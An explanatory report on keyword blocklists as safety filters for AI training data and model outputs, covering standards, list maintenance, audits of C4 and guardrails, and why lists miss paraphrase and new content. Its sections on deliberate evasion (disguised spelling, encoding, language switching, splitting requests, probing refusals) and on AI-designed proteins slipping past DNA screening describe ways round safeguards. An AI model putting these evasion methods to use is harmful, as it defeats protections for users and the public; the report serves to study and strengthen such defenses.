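The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has applied since November 1, 2025. It repeats the same figures but puts them in an appendix marked "for reference". A draft companion standard on training data, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has an appendix on keyword libraries that forms part of the requirements.

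The main text of the 2025 standard also requires providers to filter all training data, and it lists keywords as one method. Providers must use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type. For models that run on a user's own device, they must review the generated content with technologies such as keyword libraries and update the libraries regularly when the device is online. This on-device rule is the most direct requirement for a blocklist on output. A small list is practical there because a phone may have no connection to a larger filter on the company's servers.

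Both documents list 31 risks. They expect classification models to cover all of them but require the keyword library to cover only the 17 described above. The remaining 14 include defamation, disclosure of trade secrets and content that contradicts common scientific knowledge. A provider would probably struggle to find keywords that identify scientific errors.

The 2024 document also uses keywords to grade models. A provider asks its model at least 1,000 test questions and checks the answers against the keyword library. At least 90% of the answers must pass. Separate checks by people and by a classifier have the same threshold. The keyword check alone would be weak evidence, since an answer can pass because the library lacks the right word.

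### From a capability to a list of words

A developer may want to block a capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A program can't search text for a capability, so someone has to find words associated with it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to filter training data. They wanted a model that had never learned the relevant biology and so couldn't explain it, even if a user later retrained the model. Filtering the training data matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and remove any filter on its output.

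To get from the capability to a list of words, O'Brien and colleagues first replaced the capability with knowledge that a public test, WMDP-Bio, measures. Its multiple-choice questions are harmless in themselves but cover related subjects, such as how viruses change. The test's makers had released 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects, including those they based the questions on. O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 of the papers to a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and asked it to extract scientific terms that are unlikely to occur in general text. In a second round, the model confirmed that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers then compared the papers with a set on general biology and kept only terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in the risky papers.

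The final list has 6,178 terms. A published sample includes "coronaviruses", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", which are ordinary words in medicine and biology. To limit false alarms, the filter acts on a document only if it contains at least two of the terms. Even so, the list alone removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase.

In a less strict version, a document that matches the list goes to a small classifier, which decides whether to remove it. Cleanfeed similarly runs a simple check on everything and looks more closely at the few items that match. The classifier reduced the share removed from the final phase to 4.96%, although the researchers set it to remove a document at an estimated probability of only about 1%. The version of the filtering that used the most computation added 0.83% to the computation needed for training,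 including preparing the list and the classifier.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the list catches about 98% of the relevant documents. They tested it on papers that had not supplied any of its terms, and on lectures, exams and articles that a model had rewritten from those papers. The test also included about 7,700 web documents, but the list had already matched them, so they couldn't reveal any misses. The 98% therefore applies to scientific papers and text derived from them, and the share of relevant web pages that the list misses is unknown.

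The web documents do give an idea of how often the list raises false alarms. Llama 3.3 labeled about 75,000 documents that the list had matched, and according to the published counts, it labeled only about 11% of them relevant. The classifier gives a similar figure. With its threshold set to 50%, the list and the classifier together removed 0.94% of the documents in the main phase, about a ninth of what the list removed alone. If these judgments are roughly right, nearly nine in ten of the documents that the list removes are harmless.

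The researchers chose to filter too much rather than too little, and the results suggest that the extra filtering did little harm. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The table compares three of them. The second test presents the four possible answers to the model separately, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Guessing would score 25% in the first two columns of results. The last column is an average over four general tests.

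| Training data | Risky biology, multiple choice | Risky biology, answers scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List, plus classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The list reduced the second score to chance and barely lowered scores on the general tests. The multiple-choice score stayed well above 25%, perhaps because a model can pick up clues from the wording of the options, although the researchers had already removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subjects.

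The same 6,178 terms would make a poor filter for a model's answers. A health assistant could hardly discuss Covid-19 without using two of them, and each false alarm would leave a patient without an answer. In training data, a false alarm removes one document among hundreds of millions, and the developer can replace it with another. Kazemi could block "Pakistan" for much the same reason.

Removing knowledge from a model doesn't restrict what it can write about a text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary that contained the answer. A model that can search the web could find such a text, so a developer who relies on the list would still need another control on what the model reads or writes.

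## How is a list kept current, and what do audits of lists find?

A blocklist needs upkeep as soon as it goes into use. People coin new terms, the model produces new phrasings, and some entries turn out to block harmless text, so the bank in the example has to keep adding and removing entries. A large list may have very few maintainers. UT1, a set of blocklists that schools often use to restrict web access, has about 3.7 million records for adult sites alone. One man, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), a paper on a web text collection filtered with UT1.

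### The life of an entry

Suppose an employee reads an old conversation and finds that the assistant told a customer to "load up on Halden Shipping". She reports the answer, its date and the reason the policy forbids it. The list's maintainer proposes the entry "load up on" and tests it against a few thousand acceptable answers. The entry matches "Don't load up on debt before you apply for a mortgage", so he adds an exception for "debt", repeats the test and releases the entry. He also keeps the original answer as a test case, to detect any later edit that would let it through again.

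A month later he reviews everything the entry has blocked. If most of it was harmless, he narrows or removes the entry and tells any other department that has copied the list about the change.

### Rules for consensus, evidence and overrides

Companies that keep their lists secret seldom explain how they maintain them. The best-documented rules come from volunteers on Mastodon, a social network of thousands of independently run servers. A moderator on one server can block another server entirely, and many moderators start from a shared blocklist. These lists show how people decide what to add and remove, but their entries are website addresses, so they provide no evidence of how well a filter catches what a language model writes.

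Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, compared five shared lists and interviewed 12 moderators. Several of the lists work by consensus, adding a server when enough other servers already block it. The draft rules in IFTAS's *CARIAD* (2024) set the threshold at 51% of the servers that IFTAS observes, which must have run for at least six months and have at least 3,000 monthly users. Staff or advisers review each new entry before release. IFTAS can also add servers from its own list, regardless of the threshold.

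A consensus rule excludes one moderator's personal dislikes, but also most of what moderators block. IFTAS found that the servers it observed all agreed on just one entry, and that more than half of the servers supported fewer than 10% of the blocks. In a 60-day pilot, the list gained three entries. Consensus also passes on any bias the voters share. IFTAS warns that its sources are mostly large, English-speaking servers in North America and Western Europe, and that the list does not protect LGBTQ people or other marginalized groups.

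Some maintainers therefore allow overrides. The moderator Seirdy publishes a list of servers that appear on at least 15 of 27 other blocklists, counting each appearance as a vote. *My Fediverse blocklists* (Seirdy, 2023) explains that a server with ten votes can be added after an extra review, and that five votes are enough if the same people already run a listed server and other moderators approve. If a server's staff support something dangerous, such as publishing people's private details, Seirdy may list it immediately with no votes. Seirdy has also left off a few servers that had more than enough votes.

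As evidence for an entry, Seirdy uses "receipts", which are archived copies of posts. Screenshots don't count, since people can doctor them, and a single user's bad post isn't enough unless the server's staff endorsed it. One receipt cited a racial slur by a server's administrator. Seirdy later found that the administrator may have been reclaiming the word, and so withdrew the receipt and moved the server to a list for contentious cases. Seirdy could make this correction only because the entry came with a reason that someone could check.

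Shared lists can also make mistakes permanent. If a server gets onto a consensus list, other servers copy the list and block that server, and their blocks then count as new votes against it. Seirdy calls this a "self-fulfilling point of no return" and avoids it by listing only servers that Seirdy's own server also blocks, so a wrongly listed server has to persuade only one person to get off the list. IFTAS instead bars the servers it observes from importing its list. Banks that pooled their phrase lists would need a similar rule.

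Removing an entry from the original list doesn't by itself remove it from the copies. IFTAS's software deletes the entry from every server that subscribes, while Seirdy publishes a separate list of retractions, which people who import only the main list will miss. Seirdy's lists also contain a few fake entries that readers of the documentation know to delete or change. If a server still has them unmodified, its administrator probably imported the list without reading it.

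The moderators whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether it is worse to block a community by mistake or to fail to block a harmful one. One said a mistaken block causes at most a temporary loss of communication, which is far less risky than leaving users open to harassment. Others thought cutting off a whole community was a serious responsibility and checked entries by hand. The bank's choice is easier in one respect, because a false alarm blocks one answer rather than a whole community, but the bank may have to make that choice thousands of times a day.

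### How many new forms are uncovered at any time

Every step between a phrase's first use and its listing takes time, and the filter passes the phrase until then. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the size of the gap:

L = λW,

where λ is the average number of new forms that appear each week, W is the average number of weeks before the maintainer lists one, and L is the average number in use but not yet on the list. If 20 new forms appear each week and each takes three weeks on average, then L = 20 × 3 = 60. The length of the list isn't in the formula. A list of 100,000 entries has the same 60 gaps as a list of 1,000 if new forms appear and get listed at the same rates.

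The law assumes that the averages stay stable over a long period, but forms can appear at irregular intervals and take different lengths of time to list. The figure of 60 also assumes that the maintainer eventually lists every form and that each entry catches its form completely. If nobody ever reports five of each week's 20 forms, the other 15 account for 45 uncovered forms at any time, and the unreported ones add 260 over a year, minus those that people stop using. The formula counts popular and rare phrases equally, so it gives the number of gaps, not the number of forbidden outputs that get through them.

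Releasing updates in batches adds to W. With weekly releases, a finished entry waits half a week on average. At 20 forms a week, that leaves ten forms uncovered even if every other step is instant. Each extra day of tests on harmless text leaves about three more uncovered. The bank can therefore reduce its misses by skipping the tests, but this causes more false alarms.

The same calculation applies to harmful entries. If the bank adds one a week and finds them only in a quarterly review, then on average each stays on the list for six and a half weeks, and the list contains six or seven of them.

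Companies that filter AI models don't appear to publish how long they take to update a filter after a new failure, so outsiders don't have the W they need to do this calculation for a real service. The nearest published figures are for lists of websites. UT1 is updated two or three times a week, Seirdy counts votes only from servers that update their lists more than once a month, and IFTAS says it typically handles removal requests within three business days. An update interval is only a minimum for W, because W starts when someone first uses the form, and weeks may pass before anyone reports it.

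### Getting a wrong entry corrected

In late 1995 AOL, a large American internet provider, banned the word "breast" from its service. It agreed to lift the ban after breast cancer patients protested online for several days, as the American Civil Liberties Union reported in *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995). The correction was easy because AOL only had to delete an entry that shouldn't have been on the list.

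A few months later, in 1996, people in Scunthorpe, an English industrial town, found that they couldn't open AOL accounts because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscene word. This case was harder because deleting the entry would have let the obscene word through. AOL could have matched whole words only or made an exception for the town. Instead, according to The New Daily (2018), an Australian news site, it renamed the town "Sconthorpe" on its servers. Tedium (2016), an online newsletter, reports that customer support told one puzzled resident that his town now had a different spelling for signing in. It also reports that a spokeswoman told the local newspaper AOL was working on a fix.

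Programmers still call this kind of false alarm the Scunthorpe problem. In 2008 the filter on the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's own name because it compared words by sound, and in Māori "wh" usually sounds like "f". The town was able to add its name to a list of exceptions because the filter was its own. In 2020 Twitter's pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, a British political adviser, out of its trending topics for about five days while he dominated the news. *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a report that several misspellings of his name did trend.

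In all these cases the people affected could see what had gone wrong, which is much harder when a list is confidential. On December 4, 2008, the Internet Watch Foundation received a report about a Wikipedia article on a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, whose cover has a photograph of a naked ten-year-old girl. The next day the foundation added the article and the page describing the picture to the list that British internet providers used to block pages. It did not list the address of the picture itself, so the image remained accessible.

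The block also affected people who had no interest in the article, which the foundation had not intended. The providers began sending all their customers' traffic to Wikipedia through a small number of machines, so millions of people shared a few addresses and Wikipedia couldn't tell vandals from other users. It responded by barring unregistered users of six providers from editing any page. Those providers together served about 95% of British residential customers.

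On December 9, after following its appeals procedure, the foundation removed the article from the list. It still considered the picture potentially illegal, but cited its context, age and wide availability. The filter used only web addresses, which contain none of this information, so a person had to decide.

Adding the entry had taken a day and removing it took four, even though Wikipedia was unusually well placed to object. It has thousands of editors who notice when something breaks, and it could find out who had listed the page. The owner of a small site might have lost visitors without finding out why. Appeal rules can also be an obstacle. IFTAS requires a request in English, from an address at the listed domain, with evidence that the problem no longer exists. The owner of a server that never had the problem can't easily provide that evidence.

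The bank's customers would be worse off than the owner of a small site, because if the filter replaces an answer with "I am unable to help with that", the customer doesn't see the original answer and can't say whether the block was a mistake. So the bank has to save blocked answers and read a sample of them itself.

### What an audit measures

An audit compares a filter's decisions with independent human judgments. As with the FLAME list, the share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how rare forbidden outputs are. Suppose the bank's assistant writes a million answers, 0.1% of them forbidden, and the filter blocks 90% of the forbidden answers and 1% of the permitted ones.

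| | Forbidden | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the blocks are correct, even though both error rates seem reasonable. For half of them to be correct, the filter's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

The table also shows why false alarms are much easier to audit than misses. An auditor who reads 500 blocked answers will find about 460 false alarms, but one who reads 500 passed answers will probably find no misses, since only about one in 9,900 is a miss. Auditors usually estimate misses by running the filter on a prepared set of forbidden texts, and the result applies only to texts like those in the set.

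When a list is secret, outsiders can test it only by submitting requests and checking the responses, as Bogost did with Coca-Cola's app. If an AI model refuses a request, outsiders usually can't tell whether the cause was a list, a classifier or the model's own training. They also can't see when an entry was added, who proposed it or how many harmless answers it has blocked.

Garden Fence's *Fediverse Blocklist*, another shared list for Mastodon, is public, but since September 2024 its maintainers have not named the servers whose blocks they use to select entries. They say that finding suitable servers willing to be named took too much time. Outsiders can look up any entry but can't check how many of those servers blocked it. Of the 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users that Zhang and colleagues checked, 364 published their own blocklist and only 169 gave any reasons for their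 blocks.

### The audit of C4

The Shutterstock list has had more scrutiny than most because Google's researchers used it to clean C4, their collection of web text. Google had published the programs that build C4, but running them costs thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released three versions of the English text, including one with every filter applied except the word list. Comparing that version with the finished C4 shows exactly what the list removed.

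| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed 30 million documents, or about 8%, but those documents contained 21% of the tokens. Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. A rule that drops a page for a single word probably removes long pages more often in any collection, because they have more chances to contain the word. In C4, it must have removed many long articles that used a listed word once.

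Dodge and colleagues also found that the list disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ identities. A word that outsiders mostly use as an insult or in pornography can be an ordinary word within a community, and the list blocks it in both cases. A model trained on C4 therefore learns from less text by and about these groups.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

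Five years later, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked whether newer systems make the same errors. They searched 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for sentences that mention a person's gender or region of origin. They found these by matching words such as nationalities and looking up named people in Wikidata, a public database.

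They ran seven systems on the sentences. Four are filters that developers use to clean training data:

- the Shutterstock list, which mainly contains sexual words
- a list of slurs from Hatebase
- a small toxicity classifier from Dolma, an open collection of training text
- HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities

The other three are guardrails, which are learned classifiers for checking prompts and answers in a live service. They are Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which comes from an academic safety benchmark.

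Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of systems using Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of sentences on which the two systems agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The Shutterstock list scored 0.498 with MD-Judge, 0.504 with Qwen3Guard and 0.249 with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with the guardrails. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed well with each other, at 0.604, but scored only 0.340 and 0.301 with Llama Guard, so both agreed more closely with a plain word list than with this third learned guardrail.

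A classifier that understood every sentence would still agree with the word list to some extent, because sentences with sexual words often are sexual, so the agreement doesn't prove that the guardrails have merely learned the list. The scores also depend on the mix of sentences, and the audit deliberately included many that a filter had flagged. The total number of sentences is a little unclear, because the paper reports 72,659 flagged and 257,210 unflagged, which add up to 329,869, but gives the total as 308,308.

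Each guardrail also labeled as unsafe between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences that all four filters had passed. For Llama Guard, more than two thirds of the ones it flagged concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters is meant to detect. MD-Judge, however, put 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful depictions of groups, which three of the filters are meant to detect.

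The next table shows how often four of the systems flagged sentences about different groups. "Cisgender" describes people who are not transgender.

| Sentences that mention | Shutterstock list | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
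| Western Europe | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that these systems erase marginalized groups twice, once from the training data and again from the model's answers. The differences are large and mostly in the same direction in all four columns. But the percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so 76.8% is not the share of all sentences about transgender people that the Shutterstock list would remove. They also don't measure how much of the flagged text was harmless. Web pages in the sample that mention Central America may be largely advertisements for sex, in which case a high rate would be partly correct.

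The paper's figures also don't fully support its claim that every system flags marginalized groups too often. The Hatebase list flagged 3.5% of the sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of those about cisgender people, because its slurs target other groups. Dolma's classifier showed little difference between groups, and HateBERT flagged almost no sentences about any group.

The guardrails received each sentence as if a user had typed it. None of the text came from a model, so the audit is only indirect evidence of how often the guardrails would block a model's answers about the same groups.

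To check the flags, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, they wanted to keep an explanation of how a wart is examined, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, and a hostile political claim about immigration, which every filter had passed but every guardrail had flagged as unsafe. They also wanted to remove some sentences that all the filters had passed, including advertisements for cannabis sweets.

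These percentages aren't false-alarm rates for the whole web, because Stranisci and colleagues chose the sample to contain extra cases on which the systems disagreed, and at least one system must be wrong in each. The students' verdicts are also an unreliable standard. The two students worked from the same instructions and gave the same answer on 85% of the sentences (κ = 0.46). They agreed slightly less than the Shutterstock list and Qwen3Guard did on the full set, though the students' sample was harder.

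## Why do lists miss paraphrase, new content and deliberate evasion?

A filter that searches for listed phrases misses any forbidden output that contains none of them. This can happen because the model has paraphrased a listed phrase, because the content is newer than the list, or because a user has worked to get an answer past the filter. In the last case, the bank's statistics on ordinary customers are a poor guide to what will happen.

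### Paraphrase

Suppose the bank's assistant recommends an investment in a sentence with four parts, and each part has a few possible wordings.

| Part | Possible wordings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | you should; I would; my advice is to; it makes sense to; you'd do well to | 5 |
| Verb | buy; pick up; invest in; put money into; stock up on; get hold of | 6 |
| Object | Halden Shipping; Halden shares; Halden stock; some Halden | 4 |
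| Ending | none; today; this week; before the results; while it's cheap | 5 |

The four parts have 5, 6, 4 and 5 wordings, and any wording of one part can be combined with any wording of the others, so there are 5 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 600 sentences that give much the same advice. In general, if a sentence has k parts with n₁, …, nₖ wordings, it has n₁ × … × nₖ versions.

The bank can cover all 600 sentences with 30 entries that each pair an opening with a verb, because an entry such as "you should buy" catches every object and every ending. If the employee who writes the list thinks of only four of the five openings and five of the six verbs, her 20 entries catch 400 of the sentences and let a third of the advice through. In general, if an entry has to match j parts of a sentence and she thinks of a share c of the wordings for each part, the list catches a share c^j of the sentences. With 90% of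 the wordings for each of three parts, it catches about 73%.

Shorter entries would catch more. The six verbs alone match all 600 sentences, but they also match an answer about how to put money into a savings account. Longer entries match fewer harmless answers but miss more paraphrases. If any one of five adverbs may appear before the verb, the bank needs 180 entries instead of 30. Patterns that allow any single word in that position bring the number back to 30, but they also block "you should never buy".

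The table covers only one sentence structure. "If it were my money, it would be in Halden Shipping by Friday" contains none of the table's openings or verbs. Nobody can calculate how many such sentences there are, because there is no list of sentence structures to multiply.

The usual fix is to have a language model write the variations, as Bakulin and colleagues did for their medical service. Their list caught 90.9% of the forbidden messages in their own test, but such a result depends on the forbidden messages resembling the ones the model wrote.

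A developer can also put the list in the model's instructions and leave the model to find acceptable wording. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes this approach in Lita, a chat companion that nine of the developers' colleagues used for about a month. Lita wrote in Japanese and ran on Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In early trials its messages were too poetic, and a one-line instruction not to become poem-like didn't fix this. The developers then added a list of nine banned expressions, with worked examples, to the instructions. No filter enforced the ban.

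The ban applied when Lita wrote to people but not when it wrote notes about itself for its own memory, so Ikeda and Ishikawa could compare the two kinds of text. They also counted words for sounds and other sensory experiences, which the instructions did not mention.

| Text | Share with a banned expression | Share with sensory words | Sensory words per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita's replies (ban applies) | 1.1% | 15.6% | 5.35 |
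| Messages Lita started (ban applies) | 0.9% | 21.7% | 5.46 |
| Lita's notes (no ban) | 17.4% | 47.3% | 10.62 |
| The colleagues' messages | 0.0% | 4.3% | 2.50 |

The banned expressions almost disappeared where the ban applied, but the sensory words remained at 2.1 to 2.2 times the colleagues' rate, after allowing for Lita's longer messages. Words about sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages Lita started and in 3.5% of the colleagues' messages, and one colleague complained of a "strong fixation on sound". The list also worked less well when an entry wasn't a word. The instructions banned the ellipsis, but 13.0% of Lita's replies contained one.

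The comparison has some weaknesses. The ban may not account for the whole drop from 17.4% to about 1%, because Lita's notes answered a prompt about what it had noticed about itself, which makes them a different kind of text from its messages. The colleagues' rate is also an imperfect baseline because it shows how they type at work, not how Lita would have written with no ban. Sensory words were only half as frequent in Lita's messages as in its notes, so the ban may also have reduced some vocabulary it didn't name. The figures come from one model with one set of instructions. Ikeda and Ishikawa claim only that a model can obey a list of words without changing its style, which their numbers support.

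A bank that wrote "never say 'strong buy' or 'you should buy'" in its assistant's instructions should expect something similar. The two phrases would become rare, but the assistant might use different wording to recommend Halden Shipping just as often, or only a little less often. The bank couldn't find out which had happened by counting the two phrases.

### New content

A list can include only items that someone has already found. If the bank lists twelve funds that it considers too risky for savers, its assistant can still recommend a thirteenth that opened last week. AI models add to the problem because they can generate new items at very little cost.

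Some of the best measurements of this failure come from biology. Many companies that make DNA to order screen requests to avoid supplying the gene for a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper on such screening, the usual software compares each ordered sequence with a database of known dangerous ones. It flags the order if the best match is a dangerous sequence and otherwise can clear it. In practice, this catches only known dangerous sequences and their close variants.

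The database is a blocklist with approximate matching, and proteins can be paraphrased too. A gene contains the instructions for a protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. Two quite different chains can fold into similar shapes and may then do the same job. AI protein-design programs can now propose such alternatives. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz calls them "paraphrased" versions and says the existing screening did not detect them adequately.

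Horvitz, Bruce Wittmann and others published the tests behind this conclusion in *Science* in October 2025. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, they generated roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins and ran them through screening software. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered versions. Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants. For variants of one toxin, detection sometimes fell to zero.

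The team then worked with the software's developers on an update, which took ten months. Ticong reports that average detection after the update was 72%. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a review of such tests, gives 97%, and Science News reports that the updated software missed about 3%. The figures seem to differ because the 72% covers all the variants, including many that probably wouldn't work as proteins, while the 97% covers the designs most likely to work.

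The number of dangerous designs that still get through therefore can't be estimated by taking 3% of 76,000, which would give about 2,300. The update clearly helped a great deal, but the exact gain can't be calculated by comparing 23% with 72%, because the first figure is for one tool and the second is an average.

The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows which variants would have kept their function or how many of the missed designs were dangerous. Somewhat reassuringly, a later laboratory study using harmless proteins suggested that the design programs it tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that still works and differs enough from the original to get past the updated software.

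In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which the updated tools stop working. They tested four tools on short pieces of redesigned sequences. The tools flagged most of the pieces that closely resembled their natural counterparts, but detection fell as the resemblance did, and one tool flagged almost none of the least similar pieces. Today's design programs appear largely unable to produce sequences so unlike the natural ones. If future programs can, and the proteins still work, Wittmann and colleagues expect the existing tools to become ineffective.

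An update of this kind makes each entry match more items similar to it, but doesn't help catch an item unlike anything on the list. If the bank adds the thirteenth fund and loosens its comparison to allow for abbreviations and misspellings, the filter will catch more mentions of those thirteen funds but still miss the fourteenth.

Loosening the comparison can also increase false alarms. The review of red-team tests cites a study of BLAST, a widely used program that searches for similar sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a resemblance to a dangerous sequence from a pathogen or toxin. A DNA company can have a specialist check each flagged order before refusing it, but the bank can't do the same because its assistant has to answer in seconds.

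### Deliberate evasion

Lists miss paraphrases and new content even when everyone is acting in good faith. A user who wants a forbidden answer can also evade the list deliberately, usually in one of a few ways.

| Kind | Why a phrase search fails | Usual repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling | The characters differ from those in the entry | Put the text into a standard form before the search | Disguises that the standard form leaves unchanged |
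| Encoding | The text contains no ordinary words until someone decodes it | Decode known formats, or block text that looks encoded | Unfamiliar formats, and false alarms on harmless code |
| Another language | The entries are in the wrong language | Keep a list for each language, or translate the text first | Languages without a list, and errors in translation |
| Splitting across requests | No single answer contains the forbidden content | Check the whole conversation or account | Requests that the service can't connect |
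| Probing | The user learns from refusals what the filter passes | Limit attempts, and give no reason for a refusal | Patient users, and details that leak |

Each repair works on the kind of evasion it was designed for, but a user can switch to another kind, and the bank has to maintain all the repairs at once. The next section explains formal proofs about encoding and splitting.

Lists in another language can fail without anyone noticing. This happened in Lita's memory, although the program at fault was meant to detect when a new note repeated an old one, not to filter unsafe output. It split both notes at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so the program treated each note as one long word. During the trial, Lita added 586 notes and observations to the two parts of its memory that used this test, and the program never found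 a match. When Ikeda and Ishikawa checked the 50 notes left in one part, no two shared even one word by the program's count.

Nothing crashed, and Lita kept writing fluently. The developers found the fault in an audit about four months after the trial. A blocklist with the same fault would pass every Japanese answer, and its records would show no forbidden outputs. The bank could easily rule this out by running one known forbidden sentence through the filter in every language its assistant can write.

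A blocklist is harder to fix when a recommendation is split across several answers. The assistant might tell a customer in one answer that Halden Shipping has doubled its profits, in another that its shares cost less than its competitors', and in a third that people of his age often hold shares. Each statement could appear in an ordinary news report, but together they come close to a recommendation.

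To test splitting, Wittmann and colleagues cut up redesigned DNA sequences and counted a sequence as detected if a tool flagged at least one piece. Two of the four tools did about as well on quite short pieces as on whole sequences, with no further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

These results probably overstate the tools' performance a little, because the test used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged when whole. The results also depend on the pieces still resembling something in the database. Wittmann and colleagues don't know whether anyone could recognize the danger of a very unusual sequence from a short piece alone. They think a screener would probably need other information, such as the rest of the order, the customer's other orders and who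 the customer is. Likewise, the bank can't find the recommendation in any one of the three answers about Halden Shipping, however good its filter, so it has to keep a record of the conversation.

Probing works because a refusal gives the user information. Bogost used it in 2016 to work out which words Coca-Cola's app refused, and he needed only a dictionary. Even a user who learns nothing from the refusals can succeed by trying often enough. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are rarely independent, because some requests will fail however often the user repeats them, and a user who pays attention to the refusals can improve with every attempt. Limiting the number of attempts therefore helps, but a bank with many thousands of customers can't make the limit very strict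 without locking out people who have just phrased a question badly.

### Average error and a user who chooses the outputs

A low average miss rate among ordinary customers gives little protection against somebody who is looking for the exceptions. Amer and colleagues express this as a lower limit on loss. Let α be the probability that a given use of the model is by an adversary, meaning someone who wants a forbidden output. Let σ be the probability that the adversary then gets a forbidden output past the filter. Let λ be the smallest loss that such an output causes. If no use has a negative loss, then

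expected loss per use ≥ ασλ.

An adversary succeeds with probability ασ, and the loss is then at least λ. Otherwise the loss is at least zero, so the average loss is at least ασλ. The filter's average error doesn't appear in this bound.

Here is an example with invented figures. The bank's assistant writes 100,000 answers a day. One use in 10,000 is by an adversary, perhaps someone who owns shares in Halden Shipping and wants a screenshot of the bank recommending them. He succeeds one time in five, and each success costs the bank at least $5,000 in complaints and legal work. So α = 0.0001, σ = 0.2 and λ = $5,000, and the expected loss is at least

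0.0001 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $0.10 per use,

or $10,000 a day. This comes from two answers a day, or 0.002% of the total, which an audit of a few hundred answers would almost certainly miss.

Suppose ordinary customers also receive 300 accidental recommendations a day, at a cost of $20 each. The bank buys a better filter that reduces these to three. The measured miss rate for ordinary customers falls by 99%, and the daily cost of these misses falls from $6,000 to $60. If the new filter is no better against the adversary, the total loss falls only from $16,000 to $10,060.

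The bank could do more by working on the three terms separately. Requiring customers to log in would probably reduce α. Paying people to try to defeat the filter would give an estimate of σ, and the bank could then fix the weaknesses they find. The bank could reduce λ by adding a notice to every answer saying that the assistant doesn't give investment advice, if a court would accept it.

None of the three is easy to measure. α can rise suddenly when someone publishes a method that works, so last year's figure may be useless. The estimate of σ applies only to the people who did the testing. Amer and colleagues note that σ is zero for every adversary if the filter is sound, but one adversary's failure doesn't prove the filter sound.

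A small α doesn't make screening unnecessary either. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience told reporters at the launch of the *Science* study that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Many companies screen their orders anyway because λ could be enormous, although Ticong reports that some don't screen at all.

An exact-phrase filter makes σ zero for the listed phrases. But the bank's losses come from recommendations, and σ for those may be close to 1 when someone knows what is on the list.

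Bakulin and colleagues' list missed 9.1% of the forbidden messages in the ordinary test, but the automated attack succeeded in 29.6% of cases with one model and 47.2% with another. For those two models, 9.1% would have been far too low an estimate of σ.

### Do classifiers escape these failures?

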